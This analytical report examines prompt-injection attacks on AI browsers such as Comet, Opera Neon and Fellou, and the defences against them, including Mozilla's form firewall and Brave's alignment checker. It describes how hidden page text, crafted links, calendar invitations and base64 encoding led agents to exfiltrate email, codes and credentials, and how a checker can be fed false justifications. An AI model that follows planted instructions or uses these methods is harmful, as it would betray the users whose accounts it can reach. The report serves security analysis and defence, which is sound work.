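Opera's team reproduced the attack in only 10 percent of its attempts, which Opera attributed to randomness in AI models' responses. Opera cited this as a reason for the low severity rating, since an attacker could not count on the attack working. It is the only success rate either side has published for any of Brave's six attacks.

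An attacker with many targets doesn't need the attack to work every time. If 1,000 Neon users ask for a summary of the malicious page and each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the attacker can expect about 100 victims. If the attacker tries ten times on one person and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

The attempts may not be independent. Opera says that Neon processes prompts differently depending on which model it chooses for a task. If the attack always worked with one model and never with the others, a user whose tasks never went to that model would be safe however often they visited the page. The estimate of 100 victims would still hold if the average success rate across users were 10 percent, but the 65 percent figure for repeated attempts would not.

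Opera also did not publish the number of attempts, which greatly affects how precise the figure is. The table shows the true success rates consistent with a 10 percent result at 95 percent confidence.

| Successes and attempts | True rates that fit | Expected victims per 1,000 exposed users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.3 to 45 percent | 3 to 445 |
| 2 in 20 | 1.2 to 32 percent | 12 to 317 |
| 10 in 100 | 5 to 18 percent | 49 to 176 |

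If Opera's team succeeded once in ten attempts, the attack could work rarely or almost half the time. A hundred attempts would have given a much more precise estimate. The company had only hours between finding the report and deploying the fix, so a small number of attempts seems more likely, though this is a guess.

Opera also argued that the attack was complex, because the user had to be lured to a particular page and then give the command that would trigger the hidden instructions. The lure is a real obstacle, since Brave's Neon payload was a transparent element in the page's code, which an attacker can easily add to their own site but usually can't add to a comment on someone else's. The attack on Comet didn't have this limitation because it worked from an ordinary Reddit comment.

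The need for a command is much less of an obstacle, since the user only had to ask for a summary. That is one of the most common requests to a browser assistant, and an attacker can encourage it by making the page long and dull. Requiring a command does reduce the number of people exposed. If one in ten Neon users who reached the page asked for a summary, 1,000 such visitors would produce 100 attempts and, at a 10 percent success rate, about 10 victims. Neon was then open only to a limited number of subscribers, so few visitors to any page would have been using it. Opera was probably right that this attack could not threaten large numbers of its users at the time. That argument is weaker for a more popular browser, or when an attacker sends the link to a chosen target.

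The 10 percent figure also covers only the wording that Brave submitted. Chen and colleagues measured what happens when an attacker keeps revising. They took injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026, added some synthetic ones, and tested them on agents built on seven models. The original injections succeeded in 0.5 to 4 percent of 1,024 tasks. The researchers then had other AI models study each failure and rewrite the injection, with up to 64 attempts per task. The success rate rose to 31 percent against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant model, and to 95 percent against Kimi K2, the least resistant.

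Attacks succeeded less often when they aimed to make the agent change something, such as a file or a message, rather than give a false answer. They worked in 8 percent of tasks against Sonnet 5 and 29 percent against GPT-5.5. None of these agents was Neon, and the researchers could watch each agent fail, which an attacker can't do on a victim's computer. But an attacker can install the same browser and practise on it, so attackers could probably improve on Opera's 10 percent figure.

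Chen and colleagues collected 32,187 injections from live pages, so people are already planting instructions for agents to find. The low success rate of those injections could explain why, as the vendors point out, no one is known to have been hurt. Thefts could also have succeeded unnoticed, since a user whose email address leaks this way may see nothing worse than a strange summary.

A low success rate also makes a fix harder to check. If Opera's update had done nothing and the attack still worked 10 percent of the time, ten retests in a row would all fail about 35 percent of the time. A tester would need 29 straight failures to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 10 percent, and 299 to be equally confident that it was below 1 percent. Brave did not say how many times it retested Neon. Brave's own success rate may have been higher than Opera's, in which case fewer retests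 would have been enough.

### Mozilla's firewall for forms

Mozilla called the Tabstack flaw a critical gap but said that Brave had reported it before it could affect users in production. Its fix differed from Perplexity's. Mozilla dismissed the detection of malicious prompts as "a losing game of pattern-matching". It assumed that a web page would sometimes fool the model and tried to prevent a fooled model from sending data out.

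The main part of the fix is what Mozilla calls an action firewall, ordinary code that sits between the agent's decisions and the browser. When the agent tries to fill in or submit a form, the firewall checks the type of field, where the value came from and whether a person has approved it. The agent may use controls such as search boxes, date pickers and sliders, but it may not fill in free-text or sensitive fields by itself, or submit a form containing unapproved data it entered.

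In Brave's attack, the agent opened a form on an outside site and typed the conversation into a text field. With the firewall in place, the model could still be persuaded to do this, but the code would block the typing. The payload's wording makes no difference, because the firewall applies a fixed rule and doesn't scan the page for suspicious phrases.

When the firewall blocks an action in an unattended run, the program prints advice on how to proceed. Mozilla hides this advice from the model so a malicious page can't use the agent to persuade the user to turn off the protection.

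An attacker might still label a text field as a search box. To limit this risk, Mozilla lets the agent submit even permitted fields only to the host of the current page. This should stop a form on a legitimate site from sending data to an attacker's server. It is less clear how the rule helps when the agent is already on the attacker's site, because the page and the attacker's server can then share a host. The check on where a value came from may cover this case, but Mozilla doesn't explain how.

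If a developer tells Tabstack to start at a particular page, Mozilla treats this as consent for the agent to interact with that site. Brave's test began on a page that the researchers controlled and moved to a form on another domain, so the consent would not have covered the form. An attacker could instead put the form on the first page. Whether the attack would then work depends on how much the consent allows, which is unclear from Mozilla's description.

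Mozilla also tagged all text from the web as external content and added a warning to the model on each block. It called this protection structural because its own code adds the tags. The model always receives the tags, but they work only if it acts on them. In Brave's test, the model had followed the page's directive while correctly noting where it came from. The firewall is the stronger protection because it still applies when the model ignores the warning.

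The firewall also restricts legitimate tasks, such as filling in a contact form or a job application, because they use the same free-text fields as Brave's attack. Developers who need these tasks can give Tabstack a list of trusted sites where the restrictions don't apply, or turn the firewall off entirely with a setting called "unsafeMode". Developers who turn it off are back to relying on the model's judgement.

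An agent can also send data out without using a form. In Brave's attacks on Fellou and, through screenshots, on Comet, the agent opened a web address that contained the stolen text. Mozilla describes no comparable check on the addresses Tabstack's agent visits in its account of the repair. Unless one exists, an attacker could tell the agent to put the conversation into a link and open it.

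## The objection that Brave's own agent faces the same problem

Simon Willison responded to Brave's first post on August 25, 2025, five days after it appeared. In a note collected in *7 posts tagged “brave”*, he accepted Brave's account of the attack on Comet without reservation and said that Brave had found "security holes you can drive a truck through". But he objected to Brave's plans for the agent it was building itself. Brave's advice included clearly separating the user's instructions from the website's content, and Willison replied that in nearly three years of attempts, no one had demonstrated a convincing way to make a language model tell them apart. He brought up the proverb about people in glass houses and said he strongly expected that the whole idea of an agentic browser extension was "fatally flawed and cannot be built safely".

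The objection applies even if Brave's engineers are careful. An agent that books flights has to read pages written by strangers, click, type and submit forms. If its model can't reliably tell whose instructions it is following, any page could make it use those abilities against the user, and good engineering can only make that less likely. Brave could hardly deny that models have this weakness, since it cites the same weakness to argue that its rivals' flaws are systemic.

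In October 2025, after Brave published the Fellou attack, Willison said he was "deeply skeptical of the browser agents category as a whole". On the day Brave released its agent, Thurrott's *Brave Makes New AI Browsing Mode Available for Early Testing* noted that the research firm Gartner had advised its business customers to block AI browsers altogether.

Willison was making a forecast, though, and he did not think all agents were hopeless. In April 2025 he had praised a Google DeepMind design called CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. One model reads only the user's request and writes the plan, and a second model, which cannot take actions, reads the untrusted text. A hostile page therefore can't add steps to the plan. Shivan Kaul Sahib, who leads Brave's security work, replied on the forum Hacker News that his team knew of the paper.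 The design is harder to use in a browser, where an agent often can't tell what to click next until it has read the page.

### Brave's advice and what it built

Brave released its agent, which it calls AI browsing, in December 2025. At first it was available only to people who used Nightly, Brave's test version, and turned on an experimental setting. The table compares the four measures that Chaikin and Sahib recommended in August with what Brave described at the release.

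| Recommendation in August 2025 | What Brave released in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Separate the user's instructions from the page's content, and always treat the content as untrusted | Security rules in the system prompt, and models trained to resist injections, such as Claude Sonnet |
| Check the model's proposed actions against the user's request | A second model, the alignment checker, which does not directly receive page content |
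| Require the user's approval for sensitive actions, whatever the agent has planned | A warning and a request for permission when the checker flags an action |
| Isolate agentic browsing from regular browsing, with as few permissions as possible | A separate browser profile that the user must deliberately open |

Brave also barred the agent from certain pages and doubled its usual rewards for people who report security flaws in AI browsing.

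Willison's criticism applies most directly to the advice to separate instructions from content. If Comet's model had reliably treated the Reddit comment as text to summarise, the attack would have failed. But labelling text as content only helps if the model acts on the label, and Tabstack's model did not. Brave acknowledged the problem in its announcement, writing that it was "still relatively easy to subvert models into performing risky actions", and it treated the system prompt and the choice of model as extra protection.

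Brave seems to have edited the recommendation after Willison criticised it. The sentence he quoted about what the browser should send "to the model" now reads "to the backend". Brave's post also warns that a model's output is potentially unsafe once the model has received both kinds of text. The passage Willison quoted does not include this warning. If Brave added it in the same edit, Willison was responding to a more optimistic proposal than the current one.

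### An agent without the user's logins

The isolated profile would have stopped the Comet attack even if the model had been completely fooled. When a user turns on AI browsing, Brave creates a new profile with its own cookies, caches and logins. Suppose the user opens the Reddit thread there and asks for a summary, and the agent follows the instructions in the hidden comment. It can't get the email address from the Perplexity account page, read the user's Gmail or post a reply on Reddit, because the new profile isn't logged in to any of those sites.

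The attack would probably not have got that far in Brave. In Comet, clicking a summary button was enough to start an agent with access to every open account. In Brave's regular profile, the same click gets a summary from ordinary Leo, which can suggest AI browsing but can't start it without the user's consent.

That division may have become less clear since. Brave announced in *Release Channel 1.93.129* that it had enabled a tool for managing browser tabs in Leo. Rearranging tabs is far less dangerous than reading email, but the tool could be riskier if it can also open new URLs, because the agents in two of Brave's demonstrations sent out stolen data just by opening a URL. The short entry doesn't describe the tool's limits.

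Logging in to sites inside the isolated profile creates a larger gap. According to Brave's help page, the profile and its data persist after the user closes the window. The page suggests asking the agent to fill a shopping cart or look for promo codes, and many people will want to log in to the shop to finish the order. If the shop emails them a code, they may log in to Gmail there too. An agent that reads Reddit in the same profile a week later can use both accounts, which recreates the conditions for the Comet attack. Brave tells testers to avoid sensitive tasks, and they can clear the profile at any time, but they have to remember to do both.

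Some attacks don't need a login. In its Tabstack test, Brave stole a conversation by having the agent paste it into a form. The same attack could work in an isolated profile, where the agent still has the user's request and whatever it has gathered during the task. In the forum thread for Privacy Guides' *Brave adds experimental agentic AI browsing feature* (2025), one commenter argued that the feature added no attack surface because it sat behind an experimental setting and opened in a new profile. That is nearly true for people who never enable it, but not for those who do. Another commenter replied that an attacker could leak information from the session or send the agent to pages the user never wanted without escaping the profile.

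Isolation also makes the agent less useful. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib gave "Book me a flight to London next Friday" as an example of what Leo would do. The help page's more modest examples are comparing prices, checking facts and loading a cart. An agent that isn't logged in to any accounts can find the cheapest fare but will have trouble paying for it. Brave thus concedes much of Willison's point, because it made its agent safer mainly by withholding the access that would have made it powerful. Brave describes complete isolation as its approach "for now" and still hopes to offer a "smart and personalized collaborator". Each account Brave lets the agent use will bring back some of the risk.

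### A second model and a conditional warning

The alignment checker is a second AI model that compares the agent's planned actions with what the user asked for. Brave gives it the system prompt, the user's request and the response of the model doing the task. It does not directly receive the web page, so a comment hidden on the page can't give it instructions directly. Google developed a similar checker for Chrome.

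The Comet attack should have been easy to catch. The user asked for a summary of a Reddit thread, and the agent proposed to open an account page, request a login code and read the user's email. None of these steps has anything to do with a summary, so a competent model would probably flag the first one.

Broader requests are harder to check. Suppose a user tells the agent to buy everything on a recipe page, and the agent adds a gift card to the cart. Someone reading the page could see whether the recipe's author had hidden an instruction about gift cards. The checker has only the proposed action and the user's request, which is to buy whatever the page lists. Keeping page text from the checker protects it from attack but also withholds the evidence it would need here.

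Brave acknowledges that a page can still attack the checker indirectly by manipulating the first model's output. For example, a payload might tell the agent to describe opening Gmail as "verifying the source of the article". The checker would then read a false justification from the model it is supposed to supervise.

An injection can also succeed without any suspicious action. Trail of Bits used a text file on the code-sharing site GitHub, and separately a PDF, to make an agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. The agent read something and answered, as its user had asked, so a checker that looks for actions outside the request would have little to flag. A wrong answer does less harm than a stolen account, but it could still matter to someone comparing products or checking a claim, two of the uses Brave recommends.

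Brave has not published the share of attacks the checker catches or how often it flags harmless actions. Perplexity published both figures for BrowseSafe, and though imperfect, they make its defence easier to judge. In its announcement, Brave describes a design, gives a reasonable argument for it, and warns that such guardrails "are not proof of safety".

When the checker flags an action, the user gets a warning and must give permission before the agent continues. This departs from Brave's own advice. In August, Chaikin and Sahib wrote that sending an email "should always prompt the user to confirm", no matter what the agent had planned, but in the released version the prompt depends on whether the checker flags the action. If an attacker gets a harmful action past the checker, the user never sees the warning, so a single mistake defeats two of the four recommended protections.

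Brave considered asking for permission on each new site but decided against it, because people who see many vague warnings learn to click through them. But a prompt of that kind might well have stopped the Comet attack. Someone who had asked for a summary of a Reddit thread would have seen a request to let the agent use Gmail, a clear sign of trouble. The drawback is that in ordinary use, an agent comparing prices across ten shops would have asked ten times. Brave's agent may still have this problem to some extent, since its help page has a troubleshooting entry for agents that ask for permission repeatedly, and calls this expected behaviour for sensitive actions.

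Users can also watch the agent work in an open tab and pause it. A Comet user who saw Gmail open during a summary could have intervened if they reacted in time. However, people usually hand over a long task so they can do something else meanwhile.

### Blocked pages and doubled rewards

The agent can't open Brave's internal pages, such as its settings, or extension pages in the Chrome Web Store. This should prevent a hijacked agent from switching off the browser's protections or installing an extension. Brave also blocks the agent from pages that don't use HTTPS, since an attacker on the network could add a payload to them, and from sites on Safe Browsing, a list of known dangerous sites.

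None of these restrictions would have affected the Comet attack, which used only Reddit, Perplexity and Gmail, all reputable sites that use https. Safe Browsing probably wouldn't have stopped the attacks that sent data to the researchers' own server, since a newly registered address isn't on the list until someone reports it. Opera's blocklist for Neon, by contrast, covers legitimate but sensitive sites, such as banks. Brave has described no equivalent and relies on the isolated profile to keep the agent away from those accounts.

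The doubled bounty rewards give outsiders a reason to look for flaws and report them to Brave first, but they don't block any attacks. Perplexity also had a bounty program when Brave attacked Comet. The value of such a program depends on how many skilled people look for flaws and on whether the company responds better than Opera, which overlooked Brave's report for six days.

### Flaws reported in Leo

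On April 9, 2025, before Brave published anything about Comet, a researcher going by stellersjay reported a prompt injection in Leo through HackerOne, the service that handles Brave's bug reports. The report was titled "Prompt Injection via GitHub Patch in Brave AI Chat (Leo)". A patch is a text file listing proposed changes to a program's code. Many public projects let strangers submit patches, so an attacker could put instructions in one, much as Chaikin later put them in a Reddit comment.

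Vulners, a database of security flaws, lists the report by stellersjay (2025), in *Brave Software*, but its entry does not describe the payload, Leo's response or any fix. Vulners gives the report a score of 7.2, which it labels high risk, but an AI system produced that score, and it is weak evidence of what an attacker could have done. The harm was probably limited, because Leo could answer questions about a page at that time but couldn't operate the browser. A successful injection would mainly have produced a misleading answer. Still, the title shows that someone had reported the same kind of flaw in Brave's assistant more than three months before Brave reported it in Comet.

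A week later, canalun, a researcher who looks for flaws in browsers, gave a talk about trying to break Leo. In his slides, *The Tale of Leo* (canalun, 2025), he reports that Leo's code labelled each part of the prompt with a role, such as system or user. He tried to pass off malicious text as coming from the user, but the model detected the trick. He found no security flaw in that part of Leo, but he did find a way to crash the browser. Leo lets people connect their own AI model, and a reply in an unexpected format caused the parsing code to fail.

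One failed attempt and one report without details don't show how often injections worked on Leo in 2025. The talk is more useful for explaining that each Leo conversation could then refer to only one document, and that moving to another page started a new conversation. As canalun pointed out, this rule kept trusted and untrusted pages in separate conversations, so a hostile page could not get at text from a private one. AI browsing can't follow that rule, because an agent that compares five shops must carry information from one page to the next. Brave's help page suggests opening several tabs and asking the agent to combine their contents. Brave now separates profiles instead of pages, which doesn't protect two sites in the same profile from each other.

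Adversa AI, a security company, is harsher about Leo in its risk profile, *Brave Leo Agent Security Risks*. It gives Leo's defences 3 points out of 15 and says that independent research has confirmed an injection through hidden page elements. The research it cites is an analysis by LayerX, which sells browser security and so also has something to gain. Adversa bases much of its scoring on what companies document. For example, it found no documented separation between Leo's system prompt and the page, although canalun had read the code and found role labels. The low score is fair criticism of how little Brave has published about Leo's default protections, but weaker evidence that those protections are missing.

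Brave fixed a more specific flaw on November 5, 2026. According to Releasebot's *Brave Release Notes*, which republishes companies' update notices, "a compromised Leo conversation frame" could approve requests to use tools without any action by the user. Leo displays its conversation in a frame with fewer privileges than the rest of the browser's interface, which limits the damage that hostile content shown there can do. An attacker would have needed another flaw to take control of that frame, and canalun had found strict limits on what code could run there. But the fault was in the approval step, which Brave relies on when its checker does raise an alarm.

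### Still a test at the end of 2026

AI browsing is still experimental, but by May 5, 2026, Brave had moved it from Nightly, its test channel, into all release channels. Anyone with the regular desktop browser can try it by finding the experimental setting and turning it on. Brave's help page still describes the feature as exclusive to Nightly, which appears to be out of date. The company's release notes from October 21 to December 2, 2026, list changes to Leo's models, prompts and video handling, but no decision to make AI browsing a standard feature.

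Meanwhile, Brave has been expanding what its agent can do. *Brave browser is testing WebMCP* (Cubbins, August 2026) reported that Brave was testing WebMCP in Nightly builds. WebMCP lets Leo call functions that a website provides, such as a flight search, instead of navigating the site's pages. This should reduce errors with buttons and menus, but it still leaves an opening for injection, because the site writes the function descriptions and returns the results, and the model has to read both.

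Nobody appears to have published a successful attack on Brave's AI browsing in the year since its release, although the University of Washington team included Leo in its tests of seven browsers. This is only mildly encouraging, because a feature hidden behind an experimental setting has few users and so attracts few attackers, and researchers who find a flaw have a financial reason to report it privately. Comet, by comparison, was a finished product that its maker was promoting heavily when Brave examined it.

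### The claim of influence on ChatGPT Atlas

On his website, Sahib writes that OpenAI "implemented several of our security recommendations" when it released ChatGPT Atlas, its agentic browser, on October 21, 2025. If so, Brave's advice was practical enough for a much larger company to adopt within two months. Sahib does not name the recommendations or cite a statement by OpenAI.

Some of Atlas's features resemble what Brave recommended. Its agent can work logged out of the user's accounts, which limits what a hijacked agent can do, much as an isolated profile does. But OpenAI was already building such protections before Brave recommended user approval for sensitive actions in August 2025. Operator, the web-browsing agent OpenAI released that January, asked users to approve important actions such as placing an order or sending an email, and required them to supervise it on sensitive sites.

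OpenAI does not appear to have credited Brave publicly. Its later work on Atlas also fits poorly with Brave's advice to keep an agent's permissions minimal. In the February 2026 entry of its *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes, OpenAI said it had made the agent more persistent at tedious tasks, such as going through hundreds of emails. That requires access to the user's inbox, the same access that made the attack on Comet so damaging. Brave may have influenced OpenAI through private conversations or by drawing attention to the problem, but the public record shows only that the two companies chose some of the same precautions.

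## What other research teams found in the same browsers

Between April and October 2025, five other teams got Comet to follow an attacker's instructions. Their results suggest that Brave had found more than a few isolated bugs, since other researchers should have had little success once the vendors fixed those. Only one outside team tested Fellou, and none appears to have published an attack on Opera Neon.

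A different attack through the same weakness is better evidence of whether the flaw lasted than a repeat of Brave's attack, because a fix for Brave's payload may leave other payloads working. Repeating Brave's attack would confirm a flaw that the vendors mostly accept already. A claim that someone has broken into a browser adds very little without details of the attack.

### How close anyone came to repeating Brave's attack

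Nobody outside the vendors appears to have published a direct reproduction of any of Brave's attacks. Opera reproduced the attack on its own browser, Neon, which is convincing evidence that the attack worked because Opera would have preferred to report that it failed.

The closest match to Brave's work on Comet is the audit that Trail of Bits carried out for Perplexity in April 2025 and published on February 20, 2026. Each of the auditors' attacks began with a request for a summary and took data from the user's Gmail, as did Brave's attack three months after the audit.

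The auditors wrote on one of their pages that its text was split into three fragments at separate addresses, and that a summary required all three. The first address redirected to Gmail. The assistant collected the "fragments", including the user's email, and then opened a fourth address that was supposed to combine them. It included the text of the email in that address, which sent the text to the auditors' server.

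Another attack used two pages. The first contained a fake message in which the user appeared to apologise for choosing the wrong page and ask the assistant to summarise a second one. The message also gave the assistant permission to share personal information with the auditors' site. The second page gave instructions for collecting the email, and the assistant treated the fake permission as real.

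Brave's attack went further than Trail of Bits's, because it needed only a Reddit comment and ended with the attacker in control of an account. But the two teams found the same weakness independently. Trail of Bits finished testing before Brave started and published six months after Brave did.

The AI security firm ActiveFence also found an attack fairly similar to Brave's. On September 14, 2025, a month after Brave's tests had suggested that Perplexity's fix worked, its researchers recorded a successful attack using instructions in an invisible page element. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the assistant displayed an upgrade notice with a link to a fake payment page. ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) describes a second version in Google Docs, where the researchers hid the instructions in an image's alt text, the description that screen readers use.

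This attack was milder than Brave's. The assistant displayed a link but took nothing from the user's accounts, and the user still had to click the link and type in their card details.

Comet blocked ActiveFence's first hidden prompts, but they began to work after the researchers reached the limit on free requests. The prompts kept working even after the limit warnings stopped. The researchers suspected that Comet had switched to a smaller model, but they couldn't see inside the product and had other theories. If they were right, two Comet users could have had different levels of protection on the same day, and a retest in which Comet blocked the attack for one user would not show that the other was safe.

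Perplexity received the report on September 16 and marked it "non-applicable" nine days later. ActiveFence published its findings on October 6. On October 9, Perplexity raised the flaw's severity and reclassified it as "Markdown/HTML Injection". Markdown is a notation for formatting text, including links, so the new label describes how the fake notice appeared in the chat window. A fix limited to formatting would remove the link, but the page could still control what the assistant wrote. ActiveFence took its post down on October 11 to give Perplexity time to fix the flaw. It restored the post four days later but did not report testing the fix.

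Guardio, which sells protection against online scams, had used hidden text against Comet in August 2025. Its researchers built a fake CAPTCHA and told the agent, in text people couldn't see, that this CAPTCHA was suitable for AI and needed only a click. The agent clicked, and the browser downloaded a file. The file was harmless, but a criminal could have supplied malware. Guardio's *Scamlexity* mentions no response from Perplexity.

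Guardio also sent Comet to a fake Walmart shop and told it to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs the agent refused, in others it asked the user to finish the purchase, and in others it entered the user's saved card details. This test is often mentioned alongside prompt injection, but it shows a different problem, because the agent did what its user had asked and failed to notice that the shop was fraudulent.

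### Instructions from links, invitations and games

An attacker can also put instructions in a link instead of hiding them on a page. Perplexity lets a link start a conversation with a question written in its URL. LayerX used this feature for an attack it named CometJacking. When the victim clicked the link, Comet treated the attacker's text as a request and looked for the answer in the assistant's memory and in connected services such as Gmail.

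Perplexity had safeguards against sending out sensitive data. LayerX got around them by telling the assistant to encode the data in base64, which represents any data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and then run a short program that sent it to the attacker. LayerX says it took email messages in one demonstration and calendar invitations in another. The attacks worked only if the victim had given Comet access to those services, or had at least used it to write an email or schedule a meeting.

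LayerX reported the attack on August 27, 2025. Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". According to CyberInsider's *Comet AI browser vulnerable to full data exfiltration via malicious URLs*, LayerX sent a second report the next day and got the same answer. It is unclear whether Perplexity later changed how Comet handles such links.

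CometJacking supports Brave's case only indirectly. In both CometJacking and Brave's attack, an agent with access to private accounts acts on a stranger's text. But Chaikin and Sahib blamed Comet for mixing page text with the user's request, and advised vendors to keep the two apart. That advice would not stop CometJacking, because the attacker's text arrives as the user's request. Perplexity could probably block much of the attack with ordinary engineering, such as showing the question and waiting for the user to press Enter.

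Calendar invitations are a more ordinary route for an attack, since anyone who knows a person's email address can usually send one. Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that sells security for AI agents, put instructions in an invitation and had Comet handle it as a routine task. Comet went through folders on the user's computer, opened files and sent their contents to the attacker. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* reports that Comet produced safety warnings during the attack, but too late to stop the data from being sent.

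Zenity's attack was more serious than Brave's attacks on browsers in one respect, because it reached files on the victim's own disk. Zenity also showed that a hijacked Comet could operate an unlocked 1Password extension, which holds the user's passwords. Zenity reported its findings to Perplexity on October 22, 2025, according to Particle.news' *Zenity Labs Details ‘PleaseFix’ Flaws in Agentic Browsers*.

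Perplexity fixed the file attack before Zenity Labs (2026) announced it on March 3. Perplexity and 1Password both released fixes to protect passwords, but The Decoder reported that users had to turn some of them on, so a standard installation remained exposed.

LayerX ran the only outside test of Fellou when it tried an attack it called BioShocking on six products. The name refers to *BioShock*, a video game whose main character has been brainwashed into obeying a certain phrase. LayerX built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers and asked each agent to solve it. The agent first answered that 2 + 2 is 4, learned that the page wanted 5, and adapted to the puzzle's rules.

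The next step required the agent to open another page and copy its text. That address redirected to a private code repository on GitHub, where the user was logged in and LayerX had stored test credentials for a remote computer. The agent copied the credentials into the game and won. LayerX reports that this worked on Comet, Fellou, ChatGPT Atlas, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome.

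BioShocking differs from most of Brave's attacks because the user had told the agent to play the game. Following the page's instructions was part of that task, at least until it meant giving up something private. Even an agent that could perfectly separate the user's words from the page's would have had to decide when to stop following those instructions. The test of Fellou, however, is consistent with Brave's finding that visible text on a page could direct Fellou's agent into the user's accounts.

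LayerX lists the flaw as fixed in Atlas and says that Anthropic's patch failed. It lists its report to Perplexity as "Closed / ignored", and Fellou never replied. Android Authority's *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (2026) reported on June 30 that most of the vendors had not fixed it.

### Claims that add little

In *Red Teaming BrowseSafe*, published in December 2025, Dror, Oxenberg and Suisa of the AI security company Lasso wrote that they had earlier "successfully compromised" Perplexity's browser and reported several vulnerabilities. They did not describe those attacks or show that they worked.

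Dror and colleagues tested BrowseSafe, the classifier Perplexity built to detect injections, on its own, without an agent. It marked 36 percent of their malicious inputs as safe, compared with 16 percent in Perplexity's own test, which used different attacks. It did worst when they disguised the text with encodings such as base32 or Pig Latin. An encoded instruction that gets past the classifier does harm only if the agent then decodes and obeys it, and they did not test whether Comet would.

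PPC Land repeated a claim that Comet was "up to 85% more vulnerable" to phishing and web attacks than Chrome and other traditional browsers. It attributed the figure to "several security firms" but didn't name them or describe any test. The figure also combines phishing with other kinds of attack, so it would be weak evidence about prompt injection even if it were well sourced.

News coverage can make one finding look like several. Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue* and Beebom's *Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions* both repeated Brave's account of its own attack. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026) credits BioShocking to LayerX and the University of Washington, but LayerX presents the work as its own. The university's researchers mainly examined how agents cross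 the boundaries between sites, as did Trail of Bits in a separate study of several unnamed browsers.

### How long the fault lasted

The table gives the latest date by which each team must have carried out its test, which is sometimes months before publication.

| Team and attack | Product | Tested by | Vendor's response | Relation to Brave's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits, summary pages | Comet | April 2025 | Perplexity said it closed the gaps before launch | Closest match, with different payloads |
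| Guardio, fake CAPTCHA | Comet | August 2025 | None reported | Different attack, same fault |
| LayerX, CometJacking | Comet | August 27, 2025 | Marked "Not Applicable" | Different attack, related fault |
| ActiveFence, fake upgrade notice | Comet | September 14, 2025 | Rejected, then raised in severity | Different attack, same fault |
| LayerX, BioShocking | Comet | October 20, 2025 | Closed or ignored | Different attack, same fault |
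| Zenity Labs, calendar invitation | Comet | October 22, 2025 | Fixed before publication | Different attack, same fault |
| LayerX, BioShocking | Fellou | October 30, 2025 | No response | Different attack, same fault |
| Dror and colleagues, earlier compromise | Comet | December 21, 2025 | None described | Claim without a demonstration |

These dates suggest that Comet's weakness was more than an isolated bug. Perplexity learned of it from its own auditors in April 2025, and outsiders were still exploiting it six months later, after several fixes.

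The evidence about 2026 is much weaker. BioShocking may not show that Comet was still vulnerable in June 2026, because LayerX had sent its report to Perplexity eight months earlier, before BrowseSafe came out, and does not say whether it tried the attack on Comet again before publishing. "Closed / ignored" describes what Perplexity did with the report, and the company could have blocked the attack without telling anyone.

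Guardio tested Comet again in March 2026. NJIT's *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam in Under Four Minutes* describes an attack that used the agent's reasoning about its actions to weaken its defences. This suggests that Comet's agent was still fairly easy to manipulate four months after BrowseSafe's release, though the result was a phishing scam, not a theft from a logged-in account.

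The evidence for a lasting fault in Fellou comes from Brave's test in August 2025 and LayerX's in October. The tests were only two months apart, and Fellou may have done nothing to fix the fault, since it didn't publicly respond to either team. The results therefore can't show whether a serious attempt at a fix would have failed.

None of these teams makes a browser that competes with Comet or Fellou, so they don't share Brave's interest in the results. But they all work for companies that sell security products or services, and most of those companies benefit when customers worry about AI agents. LayerX advertises protection for people who use Comet, and Zenity's post about the calendar attack ends with a description of its own product. Trail of Bits is a partial exception, because its client was Perplexity. Security companies have little reason to publish tests in which the browser resisted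 the attack. ActiveFence and Guardio did mention failed attempts, but neither gave a count, so the outside studies don't provide the success rates missing from Brave's posts.

### Comet, Fellou and Neon in late 2026

Perplexity is still developing Comet. Cubbins (2026), in *Perplexity updates Comet browser with optimization for iPhone Duo*, reported a new iOS version on October 20. A month earlier, the company had started charging paid "Computer credits" when the agent controls the browser (Cubbins, 2026, *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason to abandon the browser*). The change probably reduces the number of people exposed to attacks like those Brave demonstrated, since the agent has to control the browser to open Gmail and copy a code.

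*Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) reported on November 30 that users had sued Perplexity over the Comet setting that controls access to their browsing history. According to Slashdot's *Perplexity Hit With Class Action Lawsuit Over Comet Browser's Privacy Lapse* (2026), they allege that Comet sends Perplexity the full address of every site they visit, even when the setting is off and the assistant hasn't been opened. The suit concerns what Perplexity itself collects, so it has no bearing on whether a web page can hijack the agent.

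Opera Neon has left early access. Anyone with Windows 10 or 11 can install it without joining a waiting list, though the AI functions cost 19.90 euros a month, according to the September 2026 version of Zick's *Opera Neon Download*. An attack like Brave's could therefore reach more people than in October 2025, although the subscription price still limits how many people use the AI functions.

Neon's AI can also do more now than when Brave tested it. AlternativeTo's *Opera now lets anyone build browser extensions by chatting with its AI* (2026) reported that Opera added a feature in November 2026 that writes browser extensions from a description in a chat. Users can preview an extension before they install it, but people who need an AI to write the code may not be able to spot a harmful line in it.

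Fellou's current state is the hardest to establish. No one appears to have published a test of the browser since LayerX, and more than a year after Brave's report, there is no public evidence that the company has fixed the flaw.

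## Whether a hijacked agent defeats the same-origin policy

In August 2025, Brave's Chaikin and Sahib wrote that CORS and the same-origin policy, the web's main security rule, become "effectively useless" once an agent obeys a malicious page. In October, they called the same-origin policy "irrelevant" because the assistant acts with the user's logged-in privileges.

A hijacked agent does not literally defeat the same-origin policy. An agentic browser still stops a script on one site from reading another site's data, even after a page has deceived the agent. But because the policy restricts scripts, it did not stop the agent in Brave's demonstrations from moving private data from one site to another, which is the result the policy exists to prevent.

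### What the browser checked in the Opera Neon attack

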